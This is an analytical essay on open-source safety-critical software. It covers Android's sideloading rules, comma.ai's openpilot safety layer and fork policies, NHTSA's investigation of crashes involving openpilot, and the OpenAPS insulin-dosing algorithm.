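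Experienced users can still install unregistered apps. They turn on an option in the developer settings, confirm that they own the phone, restart it and wait 24 hours, according to Keverenge's *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (2026). After that they can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay gives people time to hang up and think if a scammer is pressuring them over the phone. Anyone who installs apps from a computer with ADB, a developer tool, doesn't have to wait.

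### What F-Droid fears

F-Droid called the rule a "choke point", according to *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025). The store distributes apps by many independent developers. It says it cannot force them to register with Google, and cannot register the apps itself without taking over their names. Forks are also affected, because changing an app normally changes its digital signature, and the phone may then treat the fork as a new app from an unknown developer, as Infobae explains. Whoever publishes the fork then has to register, even if the original developer already has.

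In February 2026 F-Droid, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Tor Project and 51 other organisations asked Google to drop the plan. In an open letter, Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), they objected to the fee and the government identity documents. They pointed out that sanctions prevent Google from registering developers in some countries, and that developers who write software for activists have good reason to stay anonymous. They also feared that Google could use the register to disable any app, for any reason, on every certified phone.

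Critics of Google's developer registration requirement argued that Android's existing protections were enough, and that nobody had shown otherwise. F-Droid's post, which Tesio forwarded to a mailing list in *F-Droid and Google's Developer Registration Decree*, notes that certified phones already scan for malware and disable it wherever it came from. The post concludes that Google wants control more than security. Mint also suggests a commercial motive, since Google had recently lost a court case that would force it to carry rival app stores.

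Google's figures suggest that a problem remains despite the existing protections, but they don't show that a worldwide register is the least restrictive way to deal with it. Google could have started with banking apps, for instance, or with apps that ask to read text messages, which often contain login codes. Like the agreements on forks, a register can both protect users and strengthen Google's position.

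The exception for experienced users also depends on Google, because it runs through Google Play Services. Critics quoted in Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* point out that Google could change or remove it without updating Android itself. So far Google has mostly relaxed the plan. Students and hobbyists can share apps without paying or showing identification, and Google has raised their limit from 20 devices to 50.

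In November 2026 Google announced that it would extend the rule to every country from January 2027, beginning with the same seven distributors and adding all other sources over several months. It also said that registered apps accounted for more than 99% of installs, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). This suggests most people will notice little, but popular apps dominate a count of installs, so an open-source app with 300 users could disappear without changing the percentage. The figure also doesn't show whether people are installing less malware, as the rule intended.

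Devices without Google's services are exempt, so the rule would not have stopped BADBOX 2.0. If regulators introduced an identity check for driving software, investigators could find out who published a fork that was involved in a crash. That would give its developer a reason to be careful, but the driver still wouldn't know whether the fork could detect a cyclist.

### The iPhone

Apple designs both the iPhone and its operating system, so it can offer a fix to every supported iPhone on the same day. In February 2026, about five months after the release of iOS 26, Apple said that about two thirds of iPhones were running it. According to Google's figures for December 2025, about 7.5% of Android devices were running Android 16, which was then almost six months old. The comparison exaggerates the difference in security, because many phones with an older version of Android still receive fixes,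 but it shows how much faster a new version spreads when one company controls every step of its delivery.

Infection data also favour Apple. Nokia's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2020) attributed 26.6% of the infections it detected on mobile networks to Android devices and 1.7% to iPhones, a ratio of more than 15 to one. Most of the rest were on PCs and other connected devices. Android phones outnumbered iPhones by a little under three to one worldwide, so an Android phone was perhaps five or six times as likely to be infected. This is a rough estimate, because the networks Nokia monitored may have had a different mix of phones.

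Apple's control hasn't kept out every attack. In 2015 some app developers, mostly in China, downloaded a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which secretly added malicious code to their apps. The apps passed Apple's review, and internal emails released in a later lawsuit showed that 128 million people had downloaded them. In 2021, researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto found that spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group exploited a flaw in Apple's software, even though the code was private. The spyware could take over an iPhone through a message that the owner never opened, much as Stagefright had allowed on Android.

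The iPhone differs from most Android phones in all three respects, so its better record can't show which kind of openness made Android less secure. The Nexus phones are more informative because they combined published code with updates from a single company. Their score suggests that much of Android's trouble with updates came from having many manufacturers. The freedom to install apps from anywhere is a more likely cause of the malware, and Nokia blamed it for much of the difference between Android and the iPhone.

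For openpilot, publishing the code may therefore matter less than how fixes reach drivers afterwards. Drivers who use the official version are like Nexus owners, while those who use a fork are more like owners of phones whose manufacturer has to merge the fix first.

### Faults that need no attacker

A security flaw usually does harm only if somebody exploits it. Google said in 2017 that it still knew of no confirmed case of an attacker using Stagefright against a phone's owner, although hundreds of millions of phones had been exposed. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but most of those owners probably came to no harm while they waited for a fix.

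A driving fault can injure people without an attacker exploiting it. If openpilot brakes too late for stopped cars, the danger returns whenever a car running it approaches a queue of traffic. Suppose a fault injures one extra person per million miles, and the 30,000 cars with comma.ai's device together drive 900,000 miles a day using the faulty version. The fault would injure about 31 people if a fix took five weeks to reach the cars, as it typically did for American phones, and about two if it took two days.

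Phones can also cause irreversible harm. Spyware can expose a journalist's source to a violent government, and stolen photographs stay online. But a bank can often refund stolen money, and the owner can erase the phone. The exception for experienced users makes sense for phones because the person who accepts the risk usually bears most of the loss. In a car, the driver could wait 24 hours, accept the risk and then injure a cyclist, and neither a refund nor a software update would undo the injury.

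## How openpilot limits modified versions

Comma.ai cannot test every fork before someone drives with it, so it tries to limit what any fork can make a car do. Openpilot has a **safety layer**, a small separate program that checks each command before it reaches the car and blocks those that break its rules. Other people can rewrite nearly everything else, and if they do it badly, the car may drive poorly but should not swerve into the next lane before the driver can react. Comma.ai also has rules for forks, with penalties for developers who weaken the safeguards.

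### From the camera to the steering

When openpilot is on, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, and one program only passes on the video frames. A second program feeds them to the driving model, according to DESOSA 2020's *from vision to architecture* (2020), an outside study of openpilot's design. The model is a neural network that predicts where the car should go. Earlier versions used a conventional program to turn this prediction into a path the car could follow. Comma.ai has since removed that program from steering, according to its release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, and the model now plans a path from the car's current position.

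A control program then calculates how far to turn the wheel and converts the result into the messages that this model of car uses. It does this 100 times a second, so at 65 mph the car travels about 29 centimetres between commands.

Up to this point, everything runs on the main processor of comma.ai's device. The command then goes to the panda, a circuit board with its own small processor that connects the device to the car's internal network. Early users plugged in the panda separately, but newer devices have it built in. The safety layer runs on the panda, which passes the command to the car only if the safety layer accepts it. The steering motor then turns the wheel.

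The layer also stops the panda from sending anything until the software selects a set of safety rules for the car. Until then, the panda stays in the silent mode it starts in, according to *opendbc*, the project that contains the layer's code.

### Two requirements

Comma.ai's *Safety* page gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

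For the first requirement, the layer keeps a variable called "controls_allowed", which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. While it is false, the layer blocks openpilot's commands to steer, accelerate or brake. Pressing the brake pedal must always make it false at once, according to comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. The panda itself checks the pedal, so the driver can take over even if the driving software has frozen.

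A driver can also override the steering by hand. In 2018 comma.ai required that this take less than 3 newton metres of extra turning force, which is about what a 1.6-kilogram weight would exert if hung from the side of a steering wheel 38 centimetres across.

The second requirement needs limits on the commands themselves. In simplified form, let x be the new steering command, p the previous one, L the largest command allowed and R the largest change allowed from one command to the next. The layer lets x through only if controls_allowed is true and

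|x| ≤ L and |x − p| ≤ R

Suppose the maximum steering command, L, is 300 and the largest allowed change between commands, R, is 10. If a faulty model jumps from 20 to 250, the layer blocks the new command because the change exceeds R, even though 250 is below L. At 100 commands a second, the software needs at least 0.3 seconds to go from no steering force to the maximum.

Comma.ai takes its limits from two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. They are the source of the 0.9 seconds that openpilot needs, at maximum actuation, to move the car one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration a is constant, the distance after t seconds is

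d = ½at²

Moving one metre in 0.9 seconds requires an acceleration of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The distance grows with the square of the time, so doubling the reaction time quadruples the distance. The figures in the table are for software that steers the wrong way as hard as the limit permits.

| Driver corrects the steering after | Car has moved sideways by |
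|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.3 metres |
| 0.9 seconds | 1 metre |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.8 metres |
| 2 seconds | 4.9 metres |

A car centred in its lane has a little under a metre of space on each side. It stays in the lane if the driver corrects the steering within half a second, but after a second and a half most of the car is in the next lane.

### Why contributors may change the rest

According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system because the driver is supposed to be ready to take over. On this view, the safety layer only has to recognise and block forbidden commands. It doesn't have to work out the right way to drive, because the driver takes over once a command is blocked.

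This is why comma.ai says that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. In engineering, **functional safety** means making sure that a malfunction does not cause dangerous behaviour. The post tells contributors they can change the driving model, the screen, the tuning and even the sensors, as long as they leave the panda's code and driver monitoring alone. In 2018 comma.ai classed a fault in the software that chooses the car's path as a matter of quality, not safety.

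The division addresses Hotz's point that nobody can write down what driving is, because an engineer can write down a maximum steering force and test whether a short program enforces it. The layer's tests cover each supported car variant, and comma.ai requires them to run every line of the code at least once. Other programs check the code against MISRA C, a set of rules meant to prevent common programming mistakes in safety-related software.

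However, running every line doesn't prove that every limit is right. If a programmer writes 3,000 instead of 300 for L, and makes the same mistake in the test, the test will run the line and pass. An independent reader might notice the mistake in the published code, but somebody also has to check that 300 keeps a real car within the 0.9-second limit. *Safety* says that comma.ai tests in vehicles before each release, but a fork developer may have only one car to test on.

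Comma.ai uses this freedom itself. In August 2025 it replaced the whole method for training its driving model, and in 2026 it released a model trained entirely in a simulation generated by another neural network, according to *openpilot 0.11*. The model could change this much while the layer kept applying limits that don't depend on how the model was trained.

But people who add cars have less of this freedom. Someone adapting openpilot to another Toyota can usually rely on the existing Toyota safety code, but a new brand needs new code because the safety layer must recognise that brand's brake signal and steering messages. Volunteers add most of the support for new cars, and comma.ai does the final safety and quality validation, according to *opendbc*. A fork can include a new brand before comma.ai has validated it. Mistakes matter most in the safety layer, and the fork's drivers then depend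 on one that a volunteer partly wrote.

### A stopped car in the lane

The layer can block a command to swerve, but it cannot issue a command to brake. Suppose a car running openpilot is following a van at 65 mph when the van changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle. If the driving model doesn't detect the vehicle, it sends no command to brake, and the car continues toward it at 65 mph.

Comma.ai's *Limitations* page lists this situation among those in which openpilot may fail to slow down, along with encountering a motorcycle or a vehicle only partly in the lane. NHTSA is investigating crashes of this kind, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Infobae reported that some of the cars may have been running forks.

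The layer can even make such a crash worse, because it limits braking as well as steering. In 2018 comma.ai set the braking limit at 3.5 m/s². At that rate, a car at 65 mph takes about 120 metres to stop. A driver braking hard on a dry road can reach about 7 m/s², which halves the braking distance, though the car travels another 29 metres for each second the driver takes to react. If openpilot detected the stopped car only 60 metres away and braked as hard as the limit allowed, it would still hit the car at about 46 mph.

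The braking limit is justified because openpilot sometimes brakes unnecessarily, as *Limitations* warns, and harder braking makes the car behind more likely to hit it. A higher limit would help when the model is right about an obstacle but do more harm when it is wrong. The layer can't distinguish these cases because it checks only commands, not road conditions.

Openpilot can also make mistakes that stay within the limits. According to *Limitations*, it may lose sight of the vehicle ahead on a bend and accelerate to the speed the driver has set. Comma.ai's 2018 limit for acceleration was 2 m/s², so the car could go from 45 to 65 mph in about four and a half seconds without exceeding it. Similarly, the car could drift into a parked truck at the edge of the road if it steered gently enough.

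The car's automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard when it detects an imminent collision, may help. openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features* says that the software replaces the factory lane keeping and, in some cars, the factory cruise control, but should preserve automatic emergency braking. The carmaker supplies this system, so its performance varies from car to car, and at highway speed it may only reduce the speed of impact.

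Comma.ai has worked on detecting stopped cars. While preparing the model for openpilot 0.10, its engineers found that 78% of low-speed video frames were left out when the model was trained to detect the vehicle ahead. They reduced this to 52%. They tested the new model on recorded drives and in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car, and reported a significant improvement, especially at low speed.

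This is useful work, but 25 simulations can reliably reveal only a model that fails often. If the 25 situations were a random sample of real ones, a model that missed one stopped car in nine would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all, since (8/9)²⁵ ≈ 0.05. Even a perfect score would therefore not rule out that failure rate. The simulations were not a random sample, so they establish less than that about real roads.

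Fork developers don't even have to run these simulations, because comma.ai's rules protect the layer and driver monitoring, not the driving model. Suppose a developer replaces the model with one that follows winding roads more smoothly but detects stopped cars two seconds later. At 65 mph, the car would travel another 58 metres before it started to brake. The fork would still pass every safety test and comply with comma.ai's rules.

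Doing nothing isn't always safe for steering either. If the steering force disappeared at 65 mph on a highway bend with a radius of 500 metres, and the wheels straightened at once, a centred car would reach the edge of its lane in about 1.1 seconds. Comma.ai knew of this danger and required in 2018 that drivers have at least one second to react. That makes doing nothing fairly safe for an attentive driver, but a driver who is reading a message may not notice until the car has left the lane.

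### Watching the driver

Openpilot needs drivers to stay attentive, so a second camera films the driver's face, and a neural network estimates which way the head is turned and whether the eyes are open. If the driver seems distracted, the device gives increasingly urgent warnings. Drivers who ignore them may be unable to use openpilot for a while.

*Limitations* states that openpilot's driver monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. Darkness, bright sunlight or a badly placed camera can interfere with it, and a driver can look straight at the road while thinking about something else.

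Carmakers have the same difficulty. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. It found that Ford's driver monitoring did not detect distraction effectively, partly because a brief glance at the road reset the warning timer. If such a system warned drivers after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked at her phone for four seconds and at the road for half a second would never get a warning, although she would be looking away 89% of the time. The finding doesn't show that openpilot's driver monitoring has the same flaw.

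Driver monitoring is also a weak point in comma.ai's argument that safety doesn't depend on a neural network. The layer is safe only if the driver is attentive, and openpilot checks the driver's attention with a neural network. This network runs on the main processor, where contributors may change almost everything, not on the panda. If driver monitoring fails, the driver can still cancel openpilot by pressing the brake pedal, but a driver who hasn't seen a stopped car ahead won't press it.

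### The rules for forks

Because a fork could weaken the safeguards, comma.ai publishes rules on its *Safety* page. Developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering, acceleration and braking. If they change the safety code, they must keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for their changes, and pass them all. Even then, they lose the right to use the openpilot trademark. If developers break the rules, comma.ai bans them and their users from its servers.

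| What happens | Consequence | Can the software still drive the car? |
|---|---|---|
| A fork changes the safety code and passes every test | It cannot use the openpilot name | Yes |
| A fork changes the safety code and drops or fails tests | Comma.ai bans its developer and users from its servers | Yes |
| A fork weakens driver monitoring or the limits on commands | The same ban | Yes |
| A driver keeps ignoring the warnings | Openpilot becomes unavailable for a while | No, provided the fork has kept this function |

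Only the measure in the last row stops a car from driving. It is a software function rather than a penalty for the developer, and the forks that most need it are the most likely to have lost it.

Losing the openpilot name does a fork very little harm, since well-known forks such as sunnypilot and FrogPilot already have their own names. The naming rule helps drivers by indicating that a version called openpilot should contain comma.ai's own safety code, but it doesn't help anyone who chose a fork because it was different.

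The test requirement could do more for safety. The tests are public, so a careful developer can use them to check whether a change to the steering code has broken the brake rule for one Honda model. Outsiders can run them too if the fork's code is public. But the MIT licence allows closed forks, and drivers then have to trust the developer's report of the results.

A server ban is mostly an inconvenience. A banned device loses access to comma.ai's online service, which drivers use to look at their recorded trips. Openpilot can still steer the car because it runs on the device and doesn't need to send recordings to comma.ai. Comma.ai has no equivalent of Google's Play Store that it could withhold.

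The ban may still influence what developers publish. Apilot, a fork, warns users that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe and will ban any device that runs it and uploads data. This probably deters some people. Larger forks also have a reputation to protect. According to sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, its official versions follow comma.ai's policy, and anyone who violates the policy will be banned from both sunnypilot's and comma.ai's channels. Sunnypilot's list forbids weaker driver monitoring and any change that keeps openpilot in control of the car's speed after the driver presses the brake.

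That last rule mentions only speed, while *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that pressing the brake pedal also cancels steering commands. Forks can therefore interpret even the most basic rule differently, and a driver who switches between them might not know how the brake pedal affects the steering.

Banning a device also has a safety drawback, because comma.ai stops receiving recordings from the kind of fork it has most reason to worry about. The NTSB found that manufacturers often lack the information they need to report crashes, because no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during a crash. If a car with a banned device hits a stopped vehicle, comma.ai may never learn of it, and the device may hold the only record of what the software did.

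### Locking the layer

The setup screen on comma.ai's device lets the owner enter the web address of other software, and a skilled owner can also replace the software on the panda. Comma.ai could impose a stricter limit by making its devices reject any safety layer it hasn't approved. Because openpilot already separates this layer from the rest, comma.ai could lock only that layer and leave the driving model, the screen and the tuning open.

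Volunteers could no longer try out a new brand of car until comma.ai had approved its safety code, although the company could give approved developers unlocked devices. Owners who found a fault in the layer would have to wait for comma.ai to fix it, much as phone owners wait for a manufacturer's update. The lock would work only on comma.ai's own devices. The project's description, *openpilot*, says the software can also run on other hardware, though less conveniently.

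Most drivers buy the ready-made device, and for them a lock would guarantee that the brake pedal and the steering limit worked in every fork. It would protect driver monitoring only if comma.ai locked that too, and developers would then need the company's approval to improve it. The driving model would stay open, so comma.ai still could not control how well a fork detects a stopped car.

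## The crashes under investigation

NHTSA is investigating whether cars running openpilot, in either comma.ai's version or a fork, detect stopped vehicles well enough. On 21 September 2026, its Office of Defects Investigation opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007. It covers about 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices, the company's three most recent models, and the openpilot software that runs on them. In five crashes, cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and four of the five injured another 11 people, some seriously.

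NHTSA learned of the crashes from a consumer complaint, from police, and from reports under its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of cars with driver assistance. According to Lambert, the agency's early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The document opening the investigation also quotes comma.ai's advertising, including a promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and a claim that the software can drive for hours without intervention. The agency apparently thinks such advertising matters. In its 2016 letter, it had predicted that some drivers would rely on the kit more than they should.

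Neither comma.ai nor Hotz answered TechCrunch's questions about the case. Infobae reported that Hotz stepped back from running the company in 2022 but is still one of its main owners.

### A police car on Interstate 10

Just before 8:30 on a Sunday evening in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 heading west on Interstate 10 near Gonzales, Louisiana, hit an empty police car. The police car was stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers died, and the driver and front passenger went to hospital with moderate injuries, according to the state police account in WBRZ's *LSP investigating crash that left 2 people from Ohio dead*. TechRadar attributed all three deaths in the investigation to this crash, but the state police counted two, so the third death occurred in the other fatal crash.

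Comma.ai reported to NHTSA that the device in the Toyota appeared to be running third-party software. TechCrunch identified the software as the fork FrogPilot. The state police account doesn't mention driver assistance, but TechCrunch connected it to comma.ai's report because the place, month, car model and stopped emergency vehicle matched.

In August, police arrested the driver and accused him of having been high on MDMA, according to WBRZ's *Washington man accused of driving high on MDMA* (2026). This is an accusation, not a court finding. If the accusation is true, he might have hit the police car even without the software. He might also have driven further than he otherwise would have because the software was steering. Openpilot's driver monitoring may not detect that a driver who is looking at the road is too impaired to react.

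To help judge the marginal risk, investigators can test whether the RAV4's factory system, which was not in use that evening, brakes for a parked police car at the same speed.

### The other four crashes

*三人死亡* ("Three dead", 2026), Du Yongfang's article in the Chinese trade publication Auto Business Review, describes two of the other crashes. In September 2025 a 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead of it on a Missouri highway at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and court papers, said the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep. In July 2026 a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 mph.

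The Missouri crash concerns driver monitoring as much as vehicle detection. If the driver was asleep with his eyes closed, openpilot should have detected this and warned him. Investigators will want to know whether driver monitoring was running, what it detected, which warnings it gave, and what happened when he didn't respond. The Accord was travelling at 82 mph, so it would have covered about 370 metres during ten seconds of unanswered warnings.

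How openpilot can respond to a sleeping driver depends on the car. In some models it controls both steering and speed, so it could slow the car down. In others it only steers, while the factory cruise control handles speed and braking. Du points out that in those cars openpilot may only be able to sound a warning or stop steering.

Lambert looked up NHTSA's five report numbers in the agency's public crash data and found four of them. Only the Louisiana crash among those four was fatal, so the missing report probably describes the second fatal crash, about which the public knows almost nothing. ITHome's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* ("Aftermarket driving system causes disaster", 2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, also says that the report numbers do not identify that crash.

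### Who was controlling the speed

NHTSA has confirmed that comma.ai's system was, in Lambert's words, "on or engaged" in multiple crashes. The difference matters because a device can be on, with its screen lit and its camera recording, while the human does all the driving. Even when openpilot is engaged, it may be controlling only the steering, so the car can steer correctly and still hit a stopped vehicle because the factory cruise control didn't brake.

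| What investigators might find | What probably failed to respond to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| The device was on, but openpilot was not engaged | The driver, and perhaps the car's emergency braking |
| Openpilot steered and the factory system controlled speed | The factory cruise control |
| Comma.ai's official version controlled speed | Comma.ai's driving model or the software around it |
| A fork controlled speed using comma.ai's model | The same model, or something the fork changed around it |
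| A fork controlled speed using a different model | The fork's model or the software around it |

In every row the driver should also have been watching the road and ready to brake.

The fourth row is the hardest to settle because FrogPilot's developer could have changed the screen and the way the car accelerates without changing the part that detects vehicles. A fault in that part would then also affect people who run comma.ai's official version. Investigators therefore need to know exactly which version of the fork the Toyota was running and any settings the owner had changed.

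It would be easy to conclude from the Louisiana crash that forks are more dangerous than the official version. Suppose that forks account for 20% of all the miles driven with comma.ai's devices and are exactly as safe as the official version. The chance that at least one of two fatal crashes involves a fork is

1 − 0.8² = 36%

If forks account for half the miles, the chance is 75%. Either way, one fatal crash with a fork would not be surprising. To find out whether forks crash more often, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drive with each version. Even comma.ai may not know this, since users can switch off the uploads.

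### Three deaths in 402 million miles

Three deaths over the 402 million miles that Comma.ai reports come to 0.75 per 100 million miles, about 30% below Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 for all American driving. Comma.ai's supporters could cite this as evidence that openpilot is safer.

Chance alone could explain the difference. At the national rate, 402 million miles would bring an average of m = 4.38 deaths. If deaths occurred independently of one another, the chance of three or fewer would be

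e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) ≈ 36%

So a system exactly as deadly as ordinary driving would have a record this good more than a third of the time. Chance plays an even larger role because one crash can kill several people, which means deaths aren't independent.

Both numbers in the rate are also doubtful. The company counts the miles itself, and its count may include miles driven with the device on but openpilot disengaged. The deaths come only from crashes that NHTSA knows about and grouped together because they involved vehicles ahead in the lane. A fatal crash in which the car drifted off the road would not be included. On the other hand, openpilot may have been disengaged in one of the fatal crashes.

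| Assumption | Deaths | Miles with openpilot engaged | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are right | 3 | 402 million | 0.75 |
| Openpilot was disengaged in the Louisiana crash | 1 | 402 million | 0.25 |
| Openpilot was engaged for half the miles | 3 | 201 million | 1.49 |
| NHTSA has missed crashes that killed two people | 5 | 402 million | 1.24 |
| Both of the last two | 5 | 201 million | 2.49 |

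The highest rate is ten times the lowest, and none of these assumptions is far-fetched.

The national rate is also a poor comparison. It includes motorcyclists, old cars without airbags, and country roads at night, while openpilot needs a fairly modern car and its users probably drive many of their miles on motorways. If similar cars on the same roads had half the national death rate, ordinary driving would have caused about 2.2 deaths over 402 million miles. Openpilot would then look about 40% more dangerous instead of 30% safer, although chance could easily explain that difference too.

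Comparing the number of crashes with Tesla's is equally misleading in the other direction. *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* (Krisher, 2021) reports that NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, opened in August 2021, covered 765,000 cars and that the agency had identified 11 crashes since 2018. That is one crash for every 70,000 cars, against one for every 6,000 comma.ai devices. But the Tesla investigation began with crashes at emergency scenes, and of the comma.ai crashes, only the one in Louisiana is known to have happened at such a scene. Counting only that crash gives one per 30,000 devices, about twice Tesla's rate, but one crash is too few to calculate a reliable rate. The comparison also ignores how long each system had been on the road and how much people used it.

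### Where the investigation could lead

A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA collects crash reports, test results and product information, and then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, which examines the suspected defect more closely. The process can end in a recall, which requires the maker to notify owners of the defect and remedy it. Opening the case doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect.

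In January 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car with their phone, after several low-speed crashes. It closed the case in April 2026 because the incidents were few and minor, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). NHTSA is unlikely to close the comma.ai case on the grounds that the crashes were minor, since three people died, but it could still conclude that openpilot wasn't controlling the speed in most of them.

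In October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires constant supervision despite its name. About 17 months later, the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026). It is now examining whether the software detects when conditions such as sun glare or fog have impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver soon enough. In crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

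The Autopilot case took even longer. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022, and Tesla agreed to the recall in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. If the comma.ai case took the same time, a recall would come in January 2029, and openpilot's driving model would probably have changed several times by then. NHTSA could prove a defect in software that hardly any users of the official version still run but some forks still use.

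### Tesla and Ford

Driver assistance systems have had trouble with stopped vehicles for years, whether or not their code was public, partly because most stationary objects near a road are harmless. A system that braked for every sign, bridge and parked car would be unusable, so engineers have to make it ignore many stationary objects, and these sometimes include a police car. The comma four, like Tesla's recent cars, relies entirely on cameras.

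The Autopilot investigation gives some idea of what NHTSA may find. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 the agency had looked at 191 crashes and set aside 85 because other drivers were involved or there was too little information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main cause appeared to be people using Autopilot on roads or in conditions it wasn't suited to. By the end, NHTSA had investigated 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023, according to *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*.

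NHTSA's Autopilot investigation started with 11 crashes and eventually covered 956, partly because time had passed and partly because the agency was looking for more. NHTSA may also find more comma.ai crashes beyond the first five. But it may set some of those five aside. If it set aside the same share as it had in the Autopilot case by 2022, it would exclude about two.

InsideEVs reported that NHTSA closed the Autopilot case and immediately opened another, covering more than 2 million cars, to check whether Tesla's December recall update had worked. The agency could at least assume that most of those cars had received the update.

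NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024 after two nighttime freeway crashes involving electric Mustangs. One person died in San Antonio that February and two in Philadelphia in March. BlueCruise had been in use just before both collisions, according to Associated Press (2024). The agency took about two months to establish this. When it opened the comma.ai case, it had not yet established for every crash that comma.ai's system was in use just beforehand.

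Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, citing the National Transportation Safety Board, says Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the board's investigators contacted the company. Ford's cars were sending it data on BlueCruise's performance, but Ford had not designed the system to transmit information about crashes.

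Ford's experience weakens the argument that controlled deployment lets a maker learn about crashes quickly. The maker can do so only if it builds a system for that purpose, and it may prefer not to know. Ford's experience is also a reason to doubt comma.ai's crash count. If a large carmaker with connected cars missed two fatal crashes for weeks, a company with a few dozen employees, whose users can turn off uploads, has probably missed some too.

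### What openness changed

Closed systems also hit stopped vehicles, so publishing openpilot's code can't be the main explanation for these crashes. If Comma.ai had sold the same device but kept all its code private, the device could still have failed to detect the police car. Publishing the code doesn't cause drivers to fall asleep either.

Openness made it harder to identify the software in a crashed car. Tesla decides which version each of its cars runs, so it can look up what it sent to that car. Comma.ai could say only that the Louisiana device appeared to be running someone else's code.

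Comma.ai could fix much of this while keeping its source code open. Whenever openpilot is engaged, the device could store the fingerprint of its software, the driver's inputs and which system is controlling speed. It could also keep the last minute of each drive in memory that survives a crash. A developer could remove the function from a fork, but most would have no reason to. A similar recorder would have helped in Ford's cars too, and the need for one doesn't depend on whether the code is public.

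The other difference is that comma.ai can't change the software on every device itself, the way Tesla could on its owners' cars. If NHTSA required a recall, comma.ai could presumably contact most of its customers, including those who run forks. The notice might persuade many FrogPilot users to switch to the official version, but they would have to do it themselves and give up the features they had chosen the fork for.

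Open code also lets investigators rerun a crash on the software involved, which they cannot do with Tesla's. The Toyota's device may not have kept its recording. If it did, and the exact version of FrogPilot is still online, NHTSA could play the last few seconds through that version and the official one to see when each detected the police car. If the official version would have braked 100 metres earlier, the fork's changes are the likely cause. If both missed the car, every driver who uses the same model needs to know. Outside engineers could repeat the test without comma.ai's help. The replay couldn't show everything, because a car that braked earlier would have filmed a different scene from then on.

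Du expects that comma.ai will have to choose between growth and control after the investigation. It could continue selling mainly to people who understand forks and their limits, or it could restrict unapproved versions, keep better records and become a more conventional maker of car equipment. It could also sell its driving model to carmakers, although they usually want to control the software in their cars. Only the second option would do much to control forks, and none of the three would by itself make openpilot better at detecting parked police cars.

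## Does openness speed innovation?

No one knows how much outside developers contribute to Comma.ai's software, which makes it harder for the company to choose between growth and control. Hotz predicted in 2016 that development would become amazingly fast once the code was public. The best evidence for his claim comes from medicine, where people with diabetes wrote and published a program that doses insulin before any company sold one.

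### How the program doses insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with the condition have to take insulin and make dozens of decisions about it every day. Too little can turn their blood acidic, an emergency called diabetic ketoacidosis, and too much can lower their glucose so far that they pass out or die.

Two devices make this easier. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and a pump delivers insulin through a thin tube. The pump supplies a background rate all day, and the wearer adds a larger dose, called a bolus, at meals. OpenAPS, the first open-source program to connect the two devices, reads the sensor, checks what the pump has recently delivered and adjusts the background rate. It predicts where glucose is heading with a simple formula:

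eventual glucose = current glucose − s × i

Here, s is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose, and i is the number of units still active in the body.

Suppose the sensor reads 280 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and one unit is still active. The program predicts that glucose will fall to 230. If the target is 110, the person needs another 2.4 units. A pump with a normal rate of 1 unit an hour would have to run at 5.8 units an hour to deliver the extra insulin in half an hour. But the program caps the rate at the lowest of three limits: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest rate scheduled that day, and four times the rate scheduled now. If the normal rate is the same all day and the pump's maximum is 5, the pump runs at 3 units an hour. The program recalculates five minutes later.

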